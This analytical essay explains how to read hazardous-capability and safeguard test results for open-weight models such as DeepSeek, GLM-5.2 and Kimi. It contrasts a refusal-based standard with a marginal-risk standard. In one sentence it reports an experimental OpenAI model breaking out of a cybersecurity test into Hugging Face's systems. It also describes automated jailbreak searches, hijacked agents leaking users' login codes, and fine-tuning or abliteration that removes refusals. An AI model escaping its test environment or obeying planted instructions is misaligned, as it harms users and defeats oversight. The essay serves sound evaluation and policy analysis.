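# Reading dangerous-capability test results when the developer has not said what safeguards it intended

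## What a hazardous-capability score measures and what safety documents add

A hazardous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm. Most of these tests cover hacking, weapons-related biology, or long tasks that a model carries out unsupervised. Developers test their own models, and the leading American companies publish the results in a system card, which describes a model's risks and the safeguards against them. Outside testers also run these evaluations, often on models whose developers have published neither a system card nor a statement of what they were trying to prevent. These testers can report what the model did, but they have a much harder time saying what the developer meant it to do, and much of the argument about the results depends on the developer's intentions.

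GLM-5.2 is a typical case. The Chinese company Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (the "weights") and run or modify it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined it within weeks. Each chapter of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has a box for the developer's own results. In the chapter on overall capability, the box contains Z.ai's claims about coding. In the chapters on cyber capability, safeguards and agent security (how well a model resists instructions an attacker has planted in the emails or documents it reads), CAISI wrote that Z.ai had reported no results. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, and its repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, have no safety results either.

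CAISI's tests found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks in which it had to develop an attack step by step. These results could mean that a safeguard failed on those ten tasks, that Z.ai never built one for that kind of work, or that Z.ai decided security professionals needed the help.

### What the tests look like

Biology tests mostly consist of questions. CAISI keeps a private set of sensitive ones and uses a grading model to mark whether each reply fully complies. It also counts how many of the keywords expected in a relevant answer appear in the reply. CAISI says this measures compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a model that confidently gives wrong instructions can appear as dangerous as one that gives correct ones. A test of biological ability needs to be marked for accuracy, for example by asking why an ordinary laboratory experiment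 failed and comparing the reply with an expert's.

In many cyber tests, the model uses a computer. For one such test, CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that repairs it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. The score depends on what the attack achieves, from crashing the program to taking control of it, so nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds right.

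An autonomy test measures how long and how well a model can work alone. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, ran a similar test for the launch of its K3 model. The launch post (Kimi, 2026) describes giving each of several models an identical isolated computer and up to 24 hours to speed up low-level code for graphics chips. Moonshot presented the result as evidence of coding skill, and it is. A tester worried about autonomy would use the same design, but would be concerned about what else a model could do in 24 hours without supervision.

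All of these scores depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt format that Z.ai had supplied, even though the problems were harmless and gave the model nothing to refuse. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or too little elicitation.

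### Ability and willingness

Refusals bring in a second quantity. A test can measure what a model is able to do and what it agrees to do, and a single score often mixes the two. If refusals have nothing to do with how hard a task is, the relation is simple:

share of tasks solved = share attempted × success rate on the tasks attempted

A model that could solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half of them scores 40%, the same as a model that refuses nothing and can solve only 40%. The first model is far more concerning if someone might steal the weights or get round the refusals, but a reader can't tell from the score alone which model was tested.

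The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and the compliance rate is the share that it answers as asked. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can answer a request only in part. Both rates measure willingness to answer rather than the quality of the answers.

The difference between a model being unable to do a task and refusing to do it has had practical consequences. In September 2026 the journalist Peter Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, described how an experimental OpenAI model had broken out of a cybersecurity test that summer and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A benchmark made of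 such tasks would have ranked the American models low on defensive security work, more because of their restrictions than their skill.

Moonshot's own benchmark tables contain the same mixture. In K3's model card, the company notes that its in-house coding benchmark includes some cybersecurity and safety-related tasks, and it reports how often rival models refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks and scored 64.8, against 72.9 for K3. If the score is a plain average and the refused tasks counted as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 74 on the 70 tasks it attempted, which is enough to close the gap. This correction is rough, because the ten refused tasks may have been harder than the rest.

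CAISI dealt with the problem by running two sets of tests. It measured capability on versions of the American models with the companies' filters switched off, and safeguards on the public versions. The refusals the developers had trained into the models stayed in place in both, so even the capability figures are not quite pure measures of ability.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

CAISI's two set-ups rest on the distinction between model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are trained into the model itself, mainly as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards are applied outside the model, on the provider's servers. They can include filters on requests and replies, monitoring for misuse by staff or software, and the power to ban users. Someone who uses a model through its developer's website encounters both kinds.

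System-level safeguards no longer apply once someone downloads a model's weights and runs it themselves. The developer cannot filter requests and answers it does not see, and it has no account to ban. The model will still refuse some requests, but the user can remove this behavior with further training or with abliteration, an edit to the weights that suppresses refusals. CAISI tested open-weight models only with prompts, including jailbreaks, which are written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. It treats its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is because a determined user will also modify the weights, though most users won't.

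Even the written rules can differ between the two routes. DeepSeek (2026), another Chinese developer, gives two entries for its acceptable use policy in the model card for its V4 models: the company's terms of service for people who use V4 through its servers, and the MIT License, a short and permissive software licence, for people who download it.

A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model, rates the model's safety as moderate on its own and superior when combined with the "risk control system" on the company's servers. Testers may therefore accurately measure different refusal rates for the same model, depending on whether they run the downloaded weights or use DeepSeek's website. The paper also warns that further training could undo the model's built-in protections.

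In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Ajay Agarwal (2026) made this comparison by testing K3 on Moonshot's own servers, with Moonshot's filter active, and on another company's servers without a filter. But he also had the model's step-by-step reasoning on in only one set-up, so a difference in results could come from the filter or from the reasoning.

### What the documents would tell a tester

Three kinds of document are missing. A system card records what the developer tested and which safeguards it put in place. A threat model describes who might misuse the model, for what purpose and with what skills, and which step a safeguard is meant to stop. A safety policy sets out in advance what the developer will do at a given level of risk. A tester can learn from a good set of these documents which misuse the developer wanted to stop, who might attempt it, in which product, and how much failure the developer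 would tolerate.

In a hypothetical case, a tester asks a model 100 hacking questions through its public chat service. The model answers 60 as asked and refuses 40, a compliance rate of 60%.

Suppose the developer had published a policy saying that the model must not help unskilled people attack computers they do not own, that the rule covers the chat service, and that no more than 5% of such requests should get through. If the tester's questions are of that kind, the model answered 60% of them when the developer's limit was 5%. This is a failed safeguard, a protection that the developer built for the domain and setting of the test but that did not stop the request.

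Suppose instead that the developer considers textbook questions about hacking legitimate, wants the model to answer them, and relies on monitoring accounts for signs of a real attack. The 40 refusals would then be the problem, because the model refused questions it was supposed to answer. The 60 answers would not show whether the monitoring works, since a list of questions may never trigger it.

Without a policy stating which safeguards the developer intended, a tester can still report, for example, that the model answered 60 of 100 questions under the test conditions. The model may have answered them because a safeguard failed, or because the developer never built one for that domain or setting. A developer can repair a failed safeguard, but if none exists, someone first has to persuade the developer that it is worth building.

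A published policy lets outsiders judge whether a developer did what it set out to do, but meeting that policy does not necessarily make the public safer. For example, a developer could announce that it tolerates a 60% compliance rate on hazardous requests and meet that standard exactly. The harm those answers could do depends on whether they are correct and on what the people asking could already do without them.

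### What the developers published at launch

Chinese open-weight developers have mostly launched their models with capability benchmarks and a licence. When DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 in January 2025, it led with performance on a par with OpenAI's o1 and the freedom to copy and commercialise R1. Later launches by DeepSeek and its competitors look much the same.

| Model and release date | Documents | What they contain on safety |
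|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 20, 2025 | Announcement and technical paper | A passage on training the model for "harmlessness"; no results of risk tests |
| DeepSeek-V4, April 24, 2026 | Model card, dated April 27 | Intended uses, and terms of service for the hosted version; no risk tests and no description of safeguards |
| GLM-5.2, June 16, 2026 | Model card and repository page | No safety results |
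| Kimi K3, July 16, 2026 | Launch post; model card for the weights afterwards | A warning about "excessive proactiveness"; no misuse tests |

The V4 technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes at length how the company set up its standard benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, code, mathematics, long documents and agent work. Moonshot promised more on K3's training and evaluation in a later technical report. Its launch post warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, which is the nearest thing in the table to a statement about autonomy risk. Moonshot leaves the safeguard to the customer, advising anyone who needs firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions.

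R1 is the best documented of the four, but its partial record settles little. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives DeepSeek one point or none for each disclosure item. DeepSeek earned a point for listing the risks it considers. The misuse risks on that list include privacy, copyright, content safety and discrimination, but the list does not name biological weapons or hacking. DeepSeek earned another point for disclosing a safeguard, a stage of training that rewards harmless answers. It earned no points on the items about publishing risk evaluations at release, stating which risks the training was meant to reduce, or reporting how well the training worked.

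So an outsider knows that DeepSeek wanted R1 to refuse something. But if R1 answers a hacking question, the outsider cannot tell whether the training failed or was never aimed at hacking. In Stanford CRFM's made-up example of an answer that would earn the point on effectiveness, the success rate of cybersecurity attacks falls from 56% before the safeguards to 10% after. With two such numbers for each risk, testers would have to guess much less.

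A developer can publish more about a model and still leave out what a tester needs. In *GLM-5.3*, the model card for the successor to GLM-5.2, Z.ai does report cyber results. It says that cyber capability grew faster than it had expected, and the model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The card has no results on safeguards, so readers have the developer's word that the model is much better at building attacks but still do not know which requests Z.ai wants it to refuse.

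### Who does the testing, and how they disagree

Government institutes have the widest access. The two most relevant here are CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI had unfiltered versions of American models that the public cannot get. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's or DeepSeek's hosted services. CAISI warns that tests of those services could produce different results, especially on safeguards. Its findings on GLM-5.2's refusals therefore apply more to the model as a person might run it at home than to Z.ai's own product.

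Nonprofits such as METR, which specialises in autonomy, need a developer's cooperation to test anything beyond the public version of a closed model. They can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, as can academics and individuals like Agarwal. Rival laboratories can usually test only what any customer can buy. *DeepSeek-V4* has gaps in its comparison tables because Moonshot's and Z.ai's services were too busy to return responses, and it leaves OpenAI's GPT-5.4 out of the long-document tests because so many queries failed. Rivals also have a commercial interest in the result, though they know better than most how to get a model to perform at its best.

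Testers can agree on every number and still disagree about how to judge a release. One view is that weak refusals in a capable model are enough to show that the release was unsafe, whatever the developer intended. Another is that only marginal risk counts, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other sources. The judgment then depends on the baseline, which is the model, person, tool or date the result is compared with. A third view is that a developer who publishes no threat model should have to show that it had safeguards before anyone gives it credit for them.

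## The view that weak refusals show an unsafe release

On this view, a release is unsafe if the model is capable enough for its help with an attack to matter, and it gives that help to someone who plainly means harm or who uses a well-known trick to get round its refusals. People can apply this test without a system card or a threat model, because an attacker gets the same help whatever the developer intended. Whether a safeguard failed or never existed affects how to fix the problem, but doesn't change the verdict.

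No model refuses every harmful request, so this view also needs a standard. Its supporters take theirs from what careful developers already do. Courts often judge negligence similarly, by comparing what someone did with what a careful person in the same trade would have done. If several companies sell capable models that refuse most requests for help with weapons or break-ins, a competitor whose model answers nearly all of them can't argue that such refusals are impossible to train.

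Open weights make the argument more pressing, because a developer that discovers a gap after release cannot recall copies already downloaded. A former OpenAI researcher who designed some of the industry's first bioweapons evaluations made this case in Lawfare. The researcher wrote that developers' testing teams had judged earlier leading models too weak to be used for extreme harm, but nobody could count on that any longer. The researcher also asked what happens when a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" is widely available.

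Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee in June 2025 that DeepSeek's models had the same risks as American ones "but without the interventions" that Anthropic and others apply. He said the main intervention his company could see made the models conform to Chinese Communist Party doctrine. If so, DeepSeek knew how to steer a model away from a subject and had mostly used that skill on politics. But Clark's wording is too strong if he means that DeepSeek did no safety training, since the company's own paper on R1 describes a stage of training for harmless answers.

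### Anthropic's bioweapons test

The best-known evidence for this view is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Jordan Schneider interviewed him for the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. Amodei said that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, in that "it had absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information."

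Amodei immediately added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," though he thought they might be later that year or the next. Earlier in the interview he had said that a model that isn't very powerful is not concerning, whether or not its developer releases the weights. So he was claiming that DeepSeek's model met the condition about willingness but not yet the one about capability. He advised DeepSeek to take the risks seriously before its models became more powerful.

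He also describes the test as checking whether a model can produce hard-to-find information, which is a matter of ability, but the result he gives, "no blocks," describes the model's willingness to do so.

Amodei did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, how many questions it had asked, how many the model answered or how many answers were correct. He did not name the comparison models or give their scores. Nor did he say whether the testers used jailbreaks, or whether they ran downloaded weights or used DeepSeek's own service. Without these details, nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the test or check how far behind the others DeepSeek's model was. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei spent much of the same interview arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. These interests are a good reason to want the missing figures, though they don't make the finding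 wrong.

Anthropic (2025) later gave some details in a March 2025 filing to the White House, which named R1 and stated that it answered most questions about turning biology into weapons, even when the malicious intent was clear. "Most" is a weaker claim than "absolutely no blocks". According to The Decoder, Anthropic did not call R1 an immediate threat in the filing and used the result to argue for better government oversight.

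In written answers to Congress after the June hearing, Clark (2025) described a test of R1-0528, an updated R1, on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, and reported Anthropic's conclusion that the model posed no materially new risk to national security. DeepSeek released that version in May, so this can't be the test that Amodei described in February. Anthropic's disclosures are good evidence that DeepSeek's models seldom refused such questions, but Anthropic repeatedly said that the answers were not dangerous, or not yet dangerous.

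### Cisco's test of R1

At about the same time, Singer, Karbasi and colleagues from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1 with a stated method. The test, which cost less than $50, used 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests. According to SecurityWeek, HarmBench's categories range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to misinformation, harassment and copyright violations. A program searched for a jailbreak for each request, and a model's score was the share of requests for which the program found one. The team set the models to give their most repeatable answers, and people checked the jailbreaks that the software had marked as successful.

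The program found a jailbreak for all 50 requests to R1. Dyos (2025) reported the result for Fortune on February 2 in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, and other outlets also led with the 100% figure. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* compared R1 with the two models that did best, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the full set of results gives a rather different picture.

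| Model | Developer | Successful jailbreaks | Out of 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 |

R1 and Llama differ by two requests, which could easily be chance. Even R1's 100% failure rate is imprecise, since a model that resists 6% of such attacks would still fail all 50 about one time in twenty. Anyone who takes o1-preview as the standard of care has to say that Meta, Google and, with GPT-4o, OpenAI also fell short of it. A supporter of this view can accept that, but most of the people who quoted the test against DeepSeek did not mention it.

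Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised its safety. Their test compared finished models, so it could not isolate a cause. Llama's result counts against the explanation, because Meta was not short of money.

The test also doesn't show that R1 would answer whatever it was asked. The program kept looking for a wording that worked, so a model that refused all 50 requests when they were worded plainly could still score 100%. Singer and colleagues wrote that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt", which is easy to misread as a statement about ordinary use.

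People often confuse Cisco's test with Anthropic's because the two became public within days of each other, both seemed to show total failure, and news stories reported them together. Some readers attached Cisco's percentages to Anthropic's bioweapons questions, but those percentages came from a set of requests that mostly had nothing to do with biological weapons, and Anthropic gave no percentages in February. Amodei claimed that blocks were missing, while Cisco's claim was about how easily a program could get round any blocks there were.

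A policy paper has reported the Cisco figures backwards. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that GPT-4o blocked 86% of the harmful prompts and Gemini blocked 64%. Those are the failure rates, so GPT-4o blocked 14% and Gemini 36%. The mistake makes DeepSeek look like almost the only model that did badly, when most of the models tested did. The paper goes on to recommend that the president ban DeepSeek under the law that Congress passed to deal with TikTok.

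### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

A former State Department official recalled in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release and that the findings then stayed inside the US Commerce Department for months. CAISI published its first full evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025.

CAISI's evaluation covered three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using the company's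 service.

CAISI tested the models' safeguards by sending them overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong puts the rate of help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses at 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. The two sources probably cover different groups of requests, but the gap is about the same size in both.

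This is much better evidence for the view than the two tests from February. The models were tested with the same kind of attack, and the American group included some of the most capable models of the time, so the comparison shows that a developer could build a capable model that resisted this jailbreak. The comparison doesn't show how R1-0528 responds to requests made without a jailbreak, and NIST's summary has no figure for that.

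CAISI also tested whether hidden instructions could hijack a model while it was working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. Hijacking harms the person or company using the model, whereas misuse usually harms a stranger, so a business choosing a model has its own reasons to care about hijacking even if nobody asks its chatbot about weapons.

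DeepSeek trailed American models in ability. NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1. On Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-competition exercises, Ticong reports scores of 40% for V3.1 and 74% for GPT-5. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented DeepSeek as both far behind and dangerous. Those two claims are in tension because a weaker model gives worse help.

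A rough calculation suggests that the gap in refusals outweighed the gap in ability. If misuse requests were like Cybench exercises, the share that ended in working help would be the compliance rate times the success rate:

DeepSeek: 94% × 40% ≈ 38%

American models: 8% × 74% ≈ 6%

This calculation mixes figures from different models and tests, and it assumes that a model's refusals don't depend on how hard the request is. Still, even if DeepSeek's ability halved again, it would remain well ahead. The calculation also weights every solved exercise equally, though many would be things an attacker could already do without the model.

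### Criticism of the CAISI report

Eric Hartford published the most detailed attack on the evaluation, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He discloses that he makes uncensored models himself, such as Dolphin. He called the report a political "hit piece" and complained that it blurred three situations: using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China; running the weights on your own computer, which sends no data anywhere; and using a copy on another company's servers.

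Hartford is right that these carry different privacy risks, but the refusal result does not depend on where data goes. CAISI got it from downloaded weights, so it applies least to people who use DeepSeek's own app. He also points out that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware, but NIST doesn't claim any in its summary of the findings.

Hartford's complaint about missing comparisons is stronger. CAISI did not test Llama, Mistral or Falcon, and he argues that doing so would have shown that open models generally have weaker safeguards than closed ones. Cisco's result for Llama supports him. But CAISI did test one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, and found that it was at least as resistant to hijacking as every DeepSeek model and, unlike them, did not help with most of the malicious requests under the jailbreak. A filter on a company's servers can't explain that, because the weights of gpt-oss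 are public. This one example shows that an open-weight developer could meet the standard, but not that most of them did.

Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", which may also be true. A model that resists one well-known technique can fall to another.

He also asks how GPT-3 would have done in 2020. GPT-3 could do far less than the models of 2025, so its poor refusals would have mattered less. The view discussed here is about capable models, judged by the practice of their own time.

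CAISI's private benchmarks are harder to defend because outsiders can't check them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing hazardous questions would spread some of the danger and let developers train their models to pass. But it means readers have to trust a government body that was carrying out a presidential plan to assess "adversary AI". The jailbreak result requires less trust than the rest because DeepSeek's weights and the jailbreaks are public. Anyone with enough computing power can write a list of malicious requests and see whether the gap appears.

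Hartford attributes the weak refusals to DeepSeek spending less money on safety training. Supporters of the view think this explains the weak refusals but does not excuse them, and it matters to them whether DeepSeek could have done better. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University had produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If Huawei is right, another company was able to train much stronger refusals into DeepSeek's model after its release, so DeepSeek could presumably have done the same before releasing it.

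The announcement does contain plenty of politics, but Hartford's charge of industrial policy fits Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statement much better than it fits the jailbreak test. Lutnick said the results show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", although CAISI had tested three models from a single company. CAISI's own wording was far more modest. MeriTalk quotes its disclaimers that the report does not assert any model's superiority "on any specific task or in general", and that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

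### Kimi K2.5 and the question of ability

In the DeepSeek results, the model seldom refused under attack but was less capable than the leading American models. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) gave supporters of this view a case in which that gap had mostly closed. It found that Moonshot's K2.5 had dual-use abilities (those useful for both legitimate and harmful work) similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but refused far fewer requests.

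A sceptic could reply that R1's answers were not good enough to matter. That reply is harder to make about K2.5, unless the sceptic would say the same about GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, whose developers thought those models needed safeguards. CAISI found a difference in the same direction a few months later, with GLM-5.2 blocking fewer sensitive biology questions than American models.

Similar ability does not settle the case by itself. Two models can have the same overall score but differ on the few tasks that would help with a weapon. Refusing a harmless request also protects nobody. K2.5 is an open-weight model, while the two American models are available only as hosted services, so someone determined to misuse K2.5 would have had an easier time even if the refusal rates had been identical.

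### How policy writers used the findings

Members of Congress took up the CAISI report as soon as it appeared. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would bring more support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. Earlier that year, Representative Haley Stevens had asked Clark about Anthropic's tests, saying that R1 answered with "minimal refusal" while American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". The contrast may hold for bioweapons questions asked directly, but the Cisco table shows that it doesn't hold for every American model or for requests with a jailbreak.

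The 2026 debate began from the same findings. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in August after Moonshot had released K3, reports that a DeepSeek model "complied with every request" from CAISI for help with hacking or online fraud, while similar American models refused almost all of them. The article does not mention that CAISI had used a well-known jailbreak. Readers will therefore think the model helps anyone who asks, when CAISI had shown that it helps anyone who has looked up the jailbreak. The difference matters more for a teenager acting on impulse than for organised criminals, who can look it up.

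The same article claims that American developers run rigorous evaluations and publish extensive documentation, and that Chinese developers "do neither". Outsiders can see what a company publishes but not every test it runs. The later version of DeepSeek's R1 paper does contain safety ratings.

The article's proposal is more careful than its account of the evidence. The author wants the government and American developers to write testing standards that cover jailbreaks and hijacking, and then apply them to every model, open or closed, American or foreign. That would turn the view into a rule and remove the double standard in how people used the Cisco results. But the author predicts, before anyone has written the thresholds, that no Chinese model would come close to passing. The author cites the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) as proof that governments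 can publish results within days. That assessment focused on K3's hacking ability, which is separate from what K3 refuses.

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Such a ban can protect agencies from hijacked AI agents and from sending data to China. It does not affect the person refusal tests are about, a stranger who has downloaded the weights and wants help with a crime.

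A month later, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. CAISI's hijacking results are directly relevant to such work, while its results on refusals of bioweapons and hacking requests have very little relevance to it.

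On misuse, the committees relied on a different argument. They wrote that people can strip the safeguards from the newest model by Z.ai (the company they call Zhipu) for a few thousand dollars in computing costs, because its weights are public. If so, better refusals would not have made the release safe against a determined attacker, and the gap between 94% and 8% would matter mainly for people without the skill or patience to modify a model. The argument applies equally to American open-weight models. The committees' first set of recommendations is to build an American alternative to the Chinese ones, and people could strip the safeguards from that too.

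Unlike the laboratory tests, the report describes an actual crime. Attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, and the committees cite public reports that the attackers used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. To blame DeepSeek's weak refusals for the breach, an investigator would still have to establish whether the attackers asked for something a better-protected model would have refused, and whether another freely available model would have done the same work.

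## The view that only added capability matters

Supporters of a second view of dangerous-capability results judge a release by its marginal risk. They assume that a determined attacker has already removed the refusals from any open-weight model, and they compare what the attacker can do with that model to what the same attacker could do before the release. Suppose the attackers of the South Korean banks could have done just as well with another free model. On this view, DeepSeek's release then added nothing to the crime, however readily its model helped.

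Good evidence supports the assumption about refusals. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss extensively to refuse harmful requests, and its own researchers then tried to undo that training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that further training that rewarded the model for complying brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% and could leave its general abilities intact.

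Leaving the refusals in place can also hide the capability a tester most needs to measure. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the experts' score of about 20%.

This approach suits models released without documentation. To find out what GLM-5.2 adds, a tester needs only its weights and other models to compare it with, and does not have to guess which requests Z.ai meant it to refuse. On this view, CAISI's jailbreak results for DeepSeek would matter little. Its finding that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the American ones would matter more, though the proper comparison is with whatever attackers could already get.

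### Comparing two worlds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the harm from deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. For a single release, that means comparing two worlds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

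With or without the release, the expected harm from one kind of attacker is roughly the number who try, times the share who succeed, times the harm each success does. If 1,000 people a year would try an attack, and 10 would succeed without the new model but 12 with it, the release adds two successful attacks a year. An honest calculation of that number requires many estimates.

| What to estimate | Without the release | With the release |
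|---|---|---|
| Attackers | How many people would try, and their skills, money and time | Whether easier access leads more people to try |
| Help available | Search engines, textbooks, existing open models, hosted models under a jailbreak | All of these plus the new model, modified as far as the attacker can manage |
| Success | The share of attempts that would work anyway | The share that would work with the new model |
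| Defence | The harm each success does against present defences | The harm after defenders have used the new model too |
| Timing | When another developer would release something similar | How much sooner attackers get the ability |

The risk a release adds depends partly on when similar models would become available anyway. If a competitor is going to publish an equally capable model in three months, the release adds three months of exposure. Those months could still matter a great deal if defenders need them to repair their systems.

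Nobody has good figures for most of this table. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies mostly had not assessed marginal risk clearly. They argue that these studies disagreed partly because they covered different parts of the calculation under different assumptions. Two years later, it was still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

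In practice, developers compare benchmark scores. They ask whether the new model scores higher than the old ones instead of how many more attacks would succeed, which is a much easier question but leaves out most of the table. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treat scores as the only thing that affects marginal risk, and note that models might also differ in how easy they are to run and modify, or in how often they make things up.

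### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the most fully documented early use of this approach. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating known biological threats. The larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach that level as released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two further questions: whether attackers could train the model to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

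To answer the first question, the researchers acted as an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained one version further on biology with a web browser and another on hacking competitions. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that neither version reached High.

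Most of the gain in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. Even so, the modified model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the High level, on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and by a single point. The extra training barely helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and it mostly failed for ordinary reasons such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Neither version could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided.

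This answer holds for a particular number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. They point out that a well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, while someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

For the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, and OpenAI answered no. However, the research paper says the release may add a small amount of new capability relevant to biological weapons. On a test of fixing laboratory procedures that are not available online, gpt-oss did significantly better than all three models, even before the extra training.

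The comparison was uneven in a way that strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. The researchers did not train the rival models for misuse or generally give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. OpenAI also showed the method to METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, who together made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent.

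Thinking Machines, an American company, later took the same approach with its Inkling models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company trained versions that comply with harmful requests because it did not regard refusals as a lasting safeguard for open weights. Those versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and were comparable to existing open models. The company called such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to reach or use.

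### Beam's rating and its trial with novices

By November 2026, a developer could base its whole safety case on this comparison. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the American company's first open-weight model "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. "Limited" means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threats people face, "relative to comparable open-weight models". The definition gives no number for what counts as "material".

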